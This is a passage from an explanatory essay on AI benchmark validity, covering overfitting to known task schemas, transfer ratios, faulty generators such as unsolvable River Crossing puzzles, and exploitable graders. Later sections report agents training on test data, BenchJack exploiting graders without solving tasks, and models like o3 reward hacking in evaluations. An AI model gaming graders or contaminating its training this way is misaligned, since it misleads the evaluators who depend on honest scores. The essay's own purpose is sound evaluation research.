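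The "unseen" levels in these experiments were also new only in a narrow sense, because every CoinRun level has the coin on the right and the same kinds of obstacle on the way. The scores show that an agent had learned CoinRun, but not that it could play any other game. Cobbe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which, even within one game, agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on which generators had produced their training levels.

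### Preparation for hand-built puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two benchmarks that preceded ARC-AGI-3, show that preparation can also work when every test task has its own rule. Both consist of static puzzles that people designed one by one. The solver sees typically three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The designers kept the test puzzles private, but the format and hundreds of example puzzles are public.

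*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team called NVARC won the 2025 competition by solving 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. NVARC trained a small model on large numbers of synthetic puzzles and used test-time training, in which the model trains further on each new puzzle's example pairs before it answers. The team built on a 2024 system that already used test-time training. That system's designers came second in 2025 with a different kind of model, which scored 16.53%. The synthetic puzzles probably helped NVARC, but the two entries differ in too many ways to tell how much.

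Developers can also prepare the harness without changing the model. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that has a model produce an answer, check it against the examples and revise it. With this harness, Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Chollet and colleagues verified the result and noted that the harnesses of this kind they had seen so far were domain-specific.

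The evidence that large developers' models had trained on ARC-like material comes from the colours one model named in its reasoning. Language models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and only the version for human eyes has colours. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model wrote, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to the digits 3 and 6.

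The model must have seen ARC's colour code in training, because nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. It is harder to know how much ARC material it had seen. ARC has been public since 2019, and its puzzles, code and discussions would appear in any large collection of web text. The Foundation infers that developers' training data include enough material in the puzzle format to raise scores. Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't determine whether this happened "accidentally or intentionally", or measure how much it helped. The colour code is good evidence of familiarity with ARC, but one model's use of it doesn't show that developers trained on millions of synthetic puzzles.

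### Harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3

After this experience, the Foundation distinguished two kinds of overfitting when it designed ARC-AGI-3. Task-specific overfitting means building an agent with knowledge of particular environments and then testing it on the same ones. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting, which is schema-level preparation, means building an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on similar games or by writing strategies for such games into its harness.

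To test how well a prepared harness works on environments it wasn't built around, the Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public environments. It then ran them on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. A harness from Duke University lets the model write Python code to search the record of its moves and the resulting screens. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of an environment called TR87, compared with 0% without a harness. On another environment, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

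*ARC-AGI-3* cites this contrast as clear evidence that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over from environments their designers have seen to new ones. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three environments the researchers worked with, so the harness carried over almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and didn't help at all in another. Two games are too few to show how often each happens. The comparison does show that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, since it would otherwise have failed at TR87 with any harness. It also shows that a score can depend almost entirely on the strategy a person has built around the model.

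Familiarity can also mislead a model when the game is new. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reviews 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning in them. Both models scored below 1% at the time. They repeatedly mistook unfamiliar environments for games they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, CoinRun and MiniGrid, a collection of generated grid worlds. GPT-5.5 thought an environment about key combinations was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. The models then wasted moves testing the rules of the wrong game.

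This finding is qualitative, because the staff didn't count how often each mistake occurred. They had AI systems compare the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. A model can also learn about CoinRun from descriptions on the web without training on the game. Still, the recordings suggest a drawback to preparation that a test on familiar schemas would miss. For example, a model trained on thousands of key-and-door rooms may look for a key in any room with a gap in the wall.

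### Agents that prepare other models

AI agents can now do some of the preparation that used to take a team of engineers. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small untuned language model, a benchmark to improve it on and ten hours with one graphics processor, at a cost of up to about $30. The agents could search the web, write code and choose their own training data, but were not allowed to train on the test questions.

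The best agent raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, far short of the 51.1% that the developers' own tuned versions reach. But an agent could do better than the developers on a narrow target. BFCL tests whether a model can turn a request into a correctly written call to a piece of software. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's own version, which it tuned for many uses rather than just this one, scores 67%. This result needs some caution because the same agent trained on BFCL's test data in several other runs. A judge model looked for such violations, and any run it flagged received the untuned model's score.

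Some agents used the test without copying it. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had got wrong and generated training examples for those kinds of failure. Kimi K2.5 read the grading files of a medical benchmark, noted the mix of topics and the marking criteria, and wrote training data to match. Rank and colleagues rightly count both as contamination, because the agents used the test to decide what training data to write.

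A public generator would let an agent do almost the same thing without breaking any rule. The agent could run the model on practice seeds and find that it often fails when the exit is nearby but on the other side of the wall, as in the room from seed 12. It could then generate 10,000 more rooms of that kind. This practice would match the test about as well as if the agent had used the test instances themselves.

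### Is preparation legitimate?

Whether preparing for a known schema matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A company that needs an agent to fetch things from locked rooms should want the developer to train it on as many such rooms as possible. If the agent can then solve any new room, it has learned a real skill, and its score on new rooms is a good forecast of how well it will do the job. Withholding the rules would make that forecast worse, because the agent would know them in real use.

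An evaluator who treats the score as a measure of general agency assumes that systems which do well in key-and-door rooms also tend to do well elsewhere, such as on an unfamiliar website. That assumption may be reasonable for systems that nobody has prepared for the rooms. But a developer who trains an agent on the rooms can raise its score without changing anything else about it, and the score is then misleading as a measure of general agency.

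The ARC Prize Foundation wants its benchmark to test systems as if they were people walking into its testing centre for the first time, with no knowledge of the games. Even those people have some preparation, since they have seen screens, buttons and other games before, and a language model's general training is a kind of preparation too. This makes it hard to draw a sharp line between prepared and unprepared systems. But general experience helps with many tasks, while practice on look-alike games may help with only one, and researchers can measure that difference.

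Another defence of preparation is that a schema might be so broad that any system that masters it has become a capable agent. A generator with thousands of different rule sets would come closer to this than one with a single kind of room. If a schema is that broad, the gains from practising on its generator should also appear on tasks that the generator can't produce.

### A transfer ratio

A simple way to express the result is a transfer ratio:

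transfer ratio = gain on an independent test / gain on the generator

Both gains are measured on the same model before and after preparation. Suppose training on key-and-door rooms raises a model's success rate on fresh rooms from 30% to 80%, a gain of 50 points. On an independent test with different rules, its success rate rises from 41% to 43%, a gain of 2 points. The transfer ratio is 2 / 50 = 0.04. If the two scores had previously risen point for point, an evaluator who relied on the generator alone would expect a 50-point gain on the independent test, 25 times the actual gain.

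A ratio near 1 means the practice helped as much elsewhere as on the generator, and a negative ratio means it lowered scores elsewhere. The ratio is only as precise as the two gains. If the independent test has 400 tasks, the scores of 41% and 43% each have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to +9 points, which gives a ratio between −0.10 and 0.18. Evaluators should therefore report both gains as well as the ratio, and be wary of the ratio when the gain on the generator is small.

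The comparison also needs a control, because almost any further training can teach a model to give its answers in the right format, which may raise both scores even if no skill carries over. A second copy of the model, trained for equally long on something unrelated, would show how much of each gain comes from further training of any kind. The independent test must also be one that the developer hasn't prepared for.

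### What happens to agents in other environments

The most direct evidence for agents is discouraging. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study from Meta published in January, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. They used four environments:

- Sokoban, a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target and can get it stuck
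- WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find a product that fits a request
- ALFWorld, household tasks that the agent carries out through written commands
- SciWorld, similar tasks in a laboratory, but harder

The researchers started with two versions of the model. The first had practised briefly in WebShop, and the second had also learned from example episodes in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They then trained each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores from the last part of training.

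The model always improved in the environment it trained in. In the other environments, its success rate fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose slightly in two. Sokoban is the closest of the four to Agentick's grid worlds, and its results look like this, in percentage points, with the transfer ratio in brackets:

| Starting version | Sokoban | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +36.0 | −5.3 (−0.15) | −19.4 (−0.54) | n/a |
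| Second | +35.7 | −1.9 (−0.05) | −4.3 (−0.12) | −5.0 (−0.14) |

The first version could do almost nothing in SciWorld before or after training, so that cell is empty. Its loss in WebShop was much larger than that of the second version, which had seen more WebShop examples. This suggests that the first version forgot what it had recently learned there.

An evaluator who tested the model only on fresh Sokoban puzzles would have seen a large improvement while the model got worse at everything else in the study. Sokoban training did less damage than training on the more realistic ALFWorld, even after Liu and colleagues doubled its length, so the result doesn't show that grid puzzles are especially bad for training. They suspect that training preserves other skills better when the environment gives the agent more information at each step and requires longer plans. They call this evidence indicative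 because they studied only four environments.

They then tested half of this idea by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training in Sokoban. The first version's success in WebShop started at 34.4% and fell to 24.8% with this change, compared with 15.0% without it, so the change prevented about half of the loss.

Other researchers have found similar losses after training in BabyAI, a generated grid world in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". One agent's success in WebShop fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. The researchers suspected that the agent had come to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. In a small follow-up experiment, one model trained with the list and another without it. Both improved by about 5 points in BabyAI and not at all in ALFWorld. This is only weak evidence against the researchers' explanation,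 because the model solved about 1 in 80 ALFWorld games before training, so its score could hardly fall.

### When the gains do carry over

Training on generated tasks can also help a model with other kinds of tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on one category of Reasoning Gym problems and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems raised its accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. But after training on algebra or games, its accuracy on ARC-style puzzles fell by about 2 percentage points from 6.5%.

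Practice on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, but the model remained poor at the games themselves, so it isn't clear what it learned. A model that fails to learn a game seems unlikely to pick up the part of it that helps with algebra. Some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers, which training rewarded separately, or from a habit of working through problems more carefully.

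On established benchmarks, the gains were less consistent. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, each model gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error of its score. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while a Llama model of similar size rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. The transfer ratio therefore depends on the model as well as the generator, so an evaluator can't assume that a ratio measured on one model holds for another. Both benchmarks consist of single questions with single answers, so they provide little evidence about how well a model acts over many steps.

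The results of Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* are closer to agency. They turned programming problems into environments in which an agent must use software tools one step at a time. In one, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see. It can ask for the list's length and look up one position at a time. If the list is 2, 5, 9, 14, 20, it might look up the third, first and second positions and then answer 9.

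CodeGym has about 13,000 environments and more than 80,000 task settings, and its tasks take 44 steps on average. After training on them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gained 8.7 points on τ-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service. CodeGym contains no customer-service tasks, but its tasks, like those in τ-bench, involve choosing tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

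In programming, the outcome seems to depend on how narrowly developers prepare. People wrote the tasks in SWE-bench, but the tasks share a format that works as a schema, and developers have built large training collections in that format. According to *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), agents trained on two of these collections do well on SWE-bench but show limited ability on other programming benchmarks, such as ones that involve writing tests or building a program from scratch.

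In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead broke down agents' work on several kinds of programming task to find the skills that these tasks share. They then generated exercises for those skills, such as finding the function that a description refers to. A model trained on these exercises, which didn't include the benchmark tasks, gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.9 on a benchmark for writing tests and 5.1 on one for building software libraries.

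These results suggest that training in a single environment tends to make an agent better there and worse elsewhere, while training on many sets of rules that share useful skills can help on new tasks. This pattern is tentative because the studies used different models, amounts of training and independent tests. The positive results also come mostly from researchers presenting new training collections that they had designed to improve performance on other tasks. A developer who only wants a high score on one benchmark has no reason to design training that way. Agentick's 37 families lie somewhere between a single grid puzzle and CodeGym's 13,000 environments, so neither group of results establishes what preparing for Agentick would do.

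### Separating disclosure from training

None of these experiments varied how much developers knew about one schema while keeping everything else the same. The CoinRun experiment changed the number of training levels, and the Meta study changed the environment. To measure how much publishing the rules weakens a test, an evaluator would need a different comparison.

An evaluator could write a new generator and recruit several teams of developers. Some teams would learn only the format, some would also get the schema, and the rest would get the generator's code. All teams would have the same starting model, budget and time. The evaluator would then test the prepared models on fresh instances and on an independent test whose rules no team had seen.

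Suppose teams with only the format gain 10 points on the generator, teams with the schema gain 45, and teams with the code gain 50, while every group gains about 2 points on the independent test. Publishing the schema would have added 35 points to the generator score without a matching gain on the independent test, and publishing the code would have added only 5 more. If gains on the independent test rose as well, the extra points would reflect skills the agents could use outside the benchmark. The experiment would need several teams at each level of disclosure, because a single talented team could account for the whole difference.

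## Which tasks have more faults, and does publication expose or repair them?

A faulty task can make a score wrong even if nobody has seen or prepared for the test. The task may have no solution, or its grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Hand-built and generated tasks can both have these faults, but the faults spread differently.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 hand-built tasks, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious fault. About 25 tasks will be faulty, and the number will rarely be below 15 or above 35. Now suppose that ten generators produce 50 tasks each, and that each generator has an independent 5% chance of a fault that ruins all its tasks. The average number of faulty tasks is still 25, but about 60% of such benchmarks will have none and 40% will have at least 50.

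New seeds don't fix a faulty task generator, because the new instances have the same fault. In Agentick, a fault in one task family would affect 100 of the 3,700 official episodes. If that family is one of the three in generalization, the fault would affect about 5.6% of the total score.

On the other hand, a reviewer only has to read ten programs instead of 500 tasks, and correcting a program repairs every instance it generates. The correction may also change which instance a seed produces. If the corrected key-and-door generator makes one extra random draw, seed 12 may give a different room, so an evaluator has to rerun older models before comparing scores.

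### Puzzles with no solution

The best-known faulty generator comes from an Apple study of reasoning in language models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested models on four kinds of puzzle, gradually increasing the size of the puzzles, and reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size.

In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, several actors and their managers (the paper calls them agents) have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's manager unless their own manager is there too, and the boat can't cross empty. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for two people with two or three pairs, and a boat for three with more pairs. But some of these puzzles are impossible:

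| Boat holds | Pairs that can cross | Pairs in the original test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | up to 5 | 4 and more, including impossible sizes |
| 4 | any number | not used |

The impossibility follows from a result about an older puzzle, missionaries and cannibals, in which cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on any bank that has missionaries. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves that six or more of each can't cross in a boat for three. The smaller case of four of each and a boat for two shows how such a proof can work. There are 26 permitted arrangements of people and boat. Legal crossings link 11 to the starting position and another 11 to the finish, and the other four are isolated. No crossing connects the two groups, so this case has no solution.

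The result carries over if we treat the managers as missionaries and the actors as cannibals. Wherever there is a manager, every actor present needs their own manager there, so the actors can't outnumber the managers. Any solution for the actors would therefore also solve the older puzzle, which has no solution with six pairs and a boat for three. *LLM+AL* (2025) lists this unsolvable case among the variations that the AI pioneer John McCarthy discussed in 1998.

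The fault was easy to miss because the grading simulator replayed the model's moves and checked that each one was legal, but never had to find a solution. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, so every impossible size added 25 certain failures per model, and these looked just like failures on a hard puzzle.

Critics led by Lawsen soon objected to the study's design. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) confirmed that some of the study's puzzles were impossible, then ran a new test with only solvable ones. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each setting. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

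Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs takes only a simple routine. With four seats in the boat, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own manager, so the routine never risks breaking a rule. The model's success showed that it could follow a simple routine for a long time, but didn't test planning under difficult constraints. The retest also used a different model, so it doesn't show that the original models would have succeeded.

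In a revised version from November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings. That is a fair defence of the results for three to five pairs, which can be solved, but the zeros for six or more pairs were never evidence about the models.

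*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends the Apple design but avoids its impossible puzzles by first checking which sizes are solvable and using a boat for four with the larger groups. The larger boat can make a puzzle with ten pairs easier than one with five, so the number of pairs no longer works as a measure of difficulty.

### How a generator can check its own tasks

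A solver check would have identified the impossible puzzles. A puzzle with six pairs has twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A computer can search all of them in well under a second. The key-and-door generator does the same kind of check when it searches for a route.

Some tasks also need a check that the solution is unique. If a Sudoku has two valid solutions and the grader stores only one, it will reject the other. To check, the generator solves the puzzle, adds a rule that excludes the solution it found, and solves it again. If there is no second solution, the first is unique.

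When a task has many acceptable solutions, the grader has to check the result instead of comparing the solution with a stored answer. The room from seed 11 has 30 shortest routes, because there are 3 ways to reach the key in three moves, 1 way from the key to the door and 10 from the door to the exit. A grader that compared the agent's moves with one stored route would reject 29 of these routes, but one that replays the moves would accept all 30.

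Running the reference solution through the grader tests both, provided that they don't share a mistake. If the search routine ignores the lock, it will accept rooms with the key on the wrong side of the wall, and about half of all rooms will be impossible. A separate grader that enforces the lock would reveal the error by rejecting many of the reference solutions. But if the search and the grader use the same faulty code for moving through doors, every reference solution will pass, and agents will also be able to walk through locked doors.

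PARAMETR-Bench, the generated set of scientific data tasks, has the same weakness in its grading. Its builder writes checklist items with blanks, called metarubrics, and the generator fills in the blanks from the data it has just made. One item checks whether the agent found a certain galaxy's redshift, a measure of how far its light has shifted towards red. If the generator gave that galaxy a redshift of 0.02978, any answer between 0.02928 and 0.03028 passes.

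Metarubrics update the checklist for each seed's data, so nobody has to rewrite it. But if the generator calculates redshifts with a wrong formula, the checklist will contain wrong values for every galaxy on every seed, and an agent that does the analysis correctly will fail. The builder says the generator itself needs validation because nobody reviews each instance by hand.

A working generator can still produce tasks with a shortcut that its designer didn't expect. In the task of finding an unknown particle's mass, the agent is supposed to read the detector's layout from an image. In one instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro never opened the image and worked out the layout from the measurements instead. This solution was legitimate, but a simplification in the task made it possible, so success doesn't prove that an agent can read the image. The simplification is in the task description, so other seeds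 have the same shortcut.

### Faults in hand-built tasks

People who write tasks individually also make many mistakes, some of which affect far more than one task. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from known problems, a survey of good practice and their own experience. It covers whether an agent can succeed at a task only if it has the intended ability, whether a passing grade means that the agent succeeded, and how results are reported.

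Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. By the paper's estimate, such faults can make scores too high or too low by up to 100% in relative terms.

In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. The grading counted an empty response as a success on these tasks. This error alone gave an agent that did nothing a score of 38%, higher than that of an agent built on GPT-4o.

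Weak tests can also pass wrong answers. KernelBench, in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, tests the code on random inputs. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a program that always returns zero passes if all the test inputs are negative. Zhu and colleagues found that gaps in this kind of testing overstated agents' success on KernelBench by 31 percentage points. When they used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimation by 33 points.

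Benchmarks written by experts also have these faults. Epoch AI, a research institute, issued a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the faulty SWE-bench Verified, later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, as estimated, a model that solved every sound task would still need to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach the 80.3% pass rate that OpenAI reported for leading models. It could pass them if their tests accept wrong solutions, or if it guesses or remembers details that the task description leaves out.

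These rates are high, but they don't prove that hand-built tasks have more faults than generated ones, because the auditors defined faults differently and nobody seems to have checked a broad sample of generators in the same way. River Crossing shows that generators can fail badly, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Automated testing can also help with hand-built tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation allows the random players that test ARC-AGI-3's games to win at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. It takes roughly 30,000 attempts without a win to be confident that the true rate is below that limit, because a player that never wins in n independent attempts could still plausibly have a success rate as high as about 3/n.

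Testing with random players doesn't show whether a game is impossible or just hard, because they lose either way, so the Foundation also needs its human testers. Neither kind of testing rules out unintended shortcuts that a clever agent could find.

### Graders that agents can exploit

An agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an audit of eight popular agent benchmarks. The researchers built an agent that looked for weaknesses in the scoring and solved no tasks. It scored at or near 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (questions for general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer).

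The team then automated this kind of audit. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, look for known kinds of weakness and test whether it can exploit them to get a high score. The agent must follow the benchmark's official procedure and rely only on information and actions available to a model during the test.

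BenchJack found 219 weaknesses in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The weaknesses fall into eight groups:

- poor separation between the agent and the grader
- answers within the agent's reach
- graders that run material supplied by the agent
- judge models that the agent's text can influence
- loose matching of answers
- gaps in the scoring logic
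- reliance on results that the agent can alter
- more permissions than the task requires

Most of these weaknesses affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Hand-built tasks usually share a harness and a grader, so a mistake in either can affect as many tasks as a mistake in a generator. People who review every task carefully still won't find a fault in this shared software.

One correction is also not always enough. After another coding agent patched the benchmarks, the original attacks almost always failed. But when BenchJack searched for new attacks, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues explain that these four already separated the agent from the grader reasonably well, while several of the others needed a new design. Three more rounds of attacks and patches on these four brought the share below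 10%, and it reached zero on OSWorld and on WebArena, a set of web tasks. Another auditor might still find attacks on those two that BenchJack missed.

The audit shows that high scores were possible without real work, but not that any developer's published score came about this way. But models sometimes cheat without being told to. Wang and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

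### What cheating does to a measure of agency

METR's main measure of agency is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was counted.

An example shows how the counting can make such a large difference. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Suppose also that the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles.

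| How to count the cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 57% | 26 hours |
| As successes | 70% | 68 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate at 16 hours is 40%, so the odds of success are 2/3. Halving the task length raises the odds to 1, a 50% success rate, so the horizon is 8 hours. If success declines slowly as tasks get longer, a moderate change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

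None of these ways of counting measures what the agent would have done without the shortcut. It might have solved some of the tasks honestly, so counting every case of cheating as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving those attempts out gives an accurate estimate only if the agent cheats as often on tasks it could solve honestly as on tasks it couldn't.

A better approach is to close the shortcut and run the same tasks again. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the inflation of a score as

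G = score with the shortcut − score without it

If an agent scores 0.90 with a shortcut and 0.35 without it, G is 0.55. In the cases with a suitable comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, so at the upper end the whole score came from the shortcut.

Shao and colleagues call a test's procedure valid if an agent needs the intended ability to succeed. They used a judge model to help examine records of 2,385 attempts at 15 agent benchmarks. They called a score misleading only if they had evidence that the test contained a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. By this standard, an agent that opens a file of answers but never uses them has not inflated its score.

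They found evidence of shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of attempts at Frontier Science and 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. These figures describe two of the 15 benchmarks, so they aren't an average. Some cases don't involve cheating in the ordinary sense. One AutoLab task is to find an efficient way to sort a list, and the best known answer is public. The agent gave that answer and got full marks, with no sign in the record that it had searched for a solution itself.

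Shao and colleagues list predictable generators as a possible shortcut. The key-and-door generator has this weakness because it sets the move limit at twice the length of the shortest route. An agent that knows this rule and sees a limit of 24 can infer that the shortest route takes 12 moves, and stop searching once it finds a route that short. The clue remains when rooms are generated from new seeds, but using the same move limit for every room would remove it.

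Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether agents' success depends on answers they come across during a test. They gave agents the same questions with only the permitted information, with an added source containing the correct answer, or with an otherwise matching source containing a wrong one. The wrong-answer source served as a control, because any extra source might change how an agent behaves.

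In the main experiment, three models answered 135 questions in four slightly different settings. They scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher when given the correct answer than when given the wrong one, so the supplied answer clearly affected their scores. The difference combines the benefit of the correct answer with the harm done by the wrong one. The models were small and fairly old, and the researchers planted the answers, so the result doesn't show how often supplied answers affect scores in real tests.

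The planted answers also affected the comparison between models. The larger of two related models led by 5.0 points when only the permitted information was available, but trailed by 0.6 points, practically a tie, when the correct answer was available too. An exposed answer can therefore hide a difference in ability, even if it raises every model's score.

Exposed answers can be hard to detect from the record. Luo and Peng tried to detect them by looking for a single source that matched both the question and the agent's answer. When they split the answer between two sources, the agents still benefited, but this method did worse than chance. With a generator, an evaluator could easily repeat their main comparison by giving an agent either the correct route through a room or a route from another seed.

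### What publication changes

The River Crossing case supports the claim that publication helps repair faults. Because Shojaee and colleagues published their rules, outsiders could identify the impossible sizes, and later researchers could build a corrected generator. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have told an impossible puzzle from a hard one.

But publishing a benchmark doesn't ensure that anyone fixes the faults outsiders find. Someone has to maintain the benchmark and pay for the repairs. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues cited research showing that the tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted incorrect fixes, which had made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. OpenAI continued to report scores on the benchmark until February 2026.

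Publication also affects which faults become known. Zhu and colleagues chose their ten benchmarks from those with open code, and BenchJack needs access to a benchmark's software. Researchers will therefore find more faults in public benchmarks even if private ones have just as many. Secrecy does not seem to guarantee quality, since Epoch kept most of FrontierMath's problems private and still had to correct 42% of them.

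Some evidence also supports the opposite claim, that publication teaches developers and models what a grader misses. Buntz reports that METR tested models on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research work, and found that they cheated in every attempt at certain tasks where they could see the scoring function. This is suggestive but not a controlled comparison, because the models may have cheated on those tasks for other reasons. To measure the effect of seeing the scoring function, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks with it hidden.

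The risk of publishing a faulty task depends on the kind of fault. Publishing an impossible puzzle does little harm, because it gives developers nothing to exploit, and it may lead to a correction. But if a grader accepts wrong answers, anyone who notices can exploit the weakness until the evaluator fixes it, and when a generator produces the tasks, the same trick works on every new instance.

Hiding the grader's code offers limited protection against such tricks. An agent could score 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing, without knowing anything about the grader. BenchJack's attacks also used only what a model could see and do during the test, although BenchJack read the code to discover them. An evaluator can run the same kind of audit privately and fix any faults it reveals before publishing the code.

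## How much of agency can a generator cover?

A generator can produce sound tasks and still test only a small part of agency. More key-and-door rooms measure more precisely how well an agent fetches keys and opens doors, but they don't show whether it can recover a lost file or work out the rules of an unknown game. Coverage depends on how many kinds of task a benchmark contains, and a large number of instances can make it easy to miss that there are only a few kinds.

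### The statistics of variety

Suppose a benchmark has K task families with n instances each, and an evaluator wants to estimate how well an agent does in a wider domain. The agent's score on one instance has three parts:

score = μ + b + w

Here μ is the agent's average over the whole domain, b is how far its average on this family differs from μ, and w is how far this instance differs from the family's average. The standard deviation of b across families is σb, and that of w within a family is σw.

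All n instances of a family share the same b, so the benchmark's mean score contains only K independent values of b, however large n is. It contains Kn independent values of w. The variance of an average is the variance of one value divided by the number of independent values, so

variance of the mean score = σb²/K + σw²/(Kn)

and the standard error is the square root of this. Take σb = 0.3 and σw = 0.4, which would fit pass-or-fail tasks that the agent passes half the time:

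| Benchmark | Instances in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 families, 1 instance each | 10 | 0.158 |
| 10 families, 10 instances each | 100 | 0.103 |
| 10 families, 1,000 instances each | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 37 families, 100 instances each | 3,700 | 0.050 |
| 100 hand-built tasks, each of a different kind | 100 | 0.050 |

The 100 hand-built tasks give a more precise estimate than 10,000 instances from ten generators. Even with unlimited instances, the standard error from ten families can't fall below 0.3/√10, or 0.095. Agentick has 37 families with 100 official episodes each, so with these spreads it would match the precision of the 100 hand-built tasks. Its total score would be slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 0.054, because it gives extra weight to families in small categories.

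The formula assumes that the families are a random sample of the wider domain, but this is rarely true because designers choose them. If all ten families take place on a grid, the error for an agent that will work on websites could be much larger than 0.095, and the formula can't be used to estimate how much larger.

Hand-built tasks can also come in groups, so they don't always have the advantage. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects. If an agent's success varied as much between projects as between the families above, and each project had the same number of tasks, the standard error would be 0.088, not much lower than with ten generators.

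The generator wins when the question is about one family. A company that only needs an agent for locked rooms doesn't care how other tasks differ from them, so σb drops out. A test of 1,000 rooms then has a standard error of 0.4/√1,000, or 0.013. The generator is also better for finding small differences between models within a family. To reliably detect a gap of 2 points, by the convention used above for contamination, each model would have to attempt about

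2 × (2.8 × 0.4 / 0.02)² = 6,272

rooms, or fewer if both attempt the same ones. A program can make these in seconds, but nobody would build them by hand.

### Generating tasks from tool sequences

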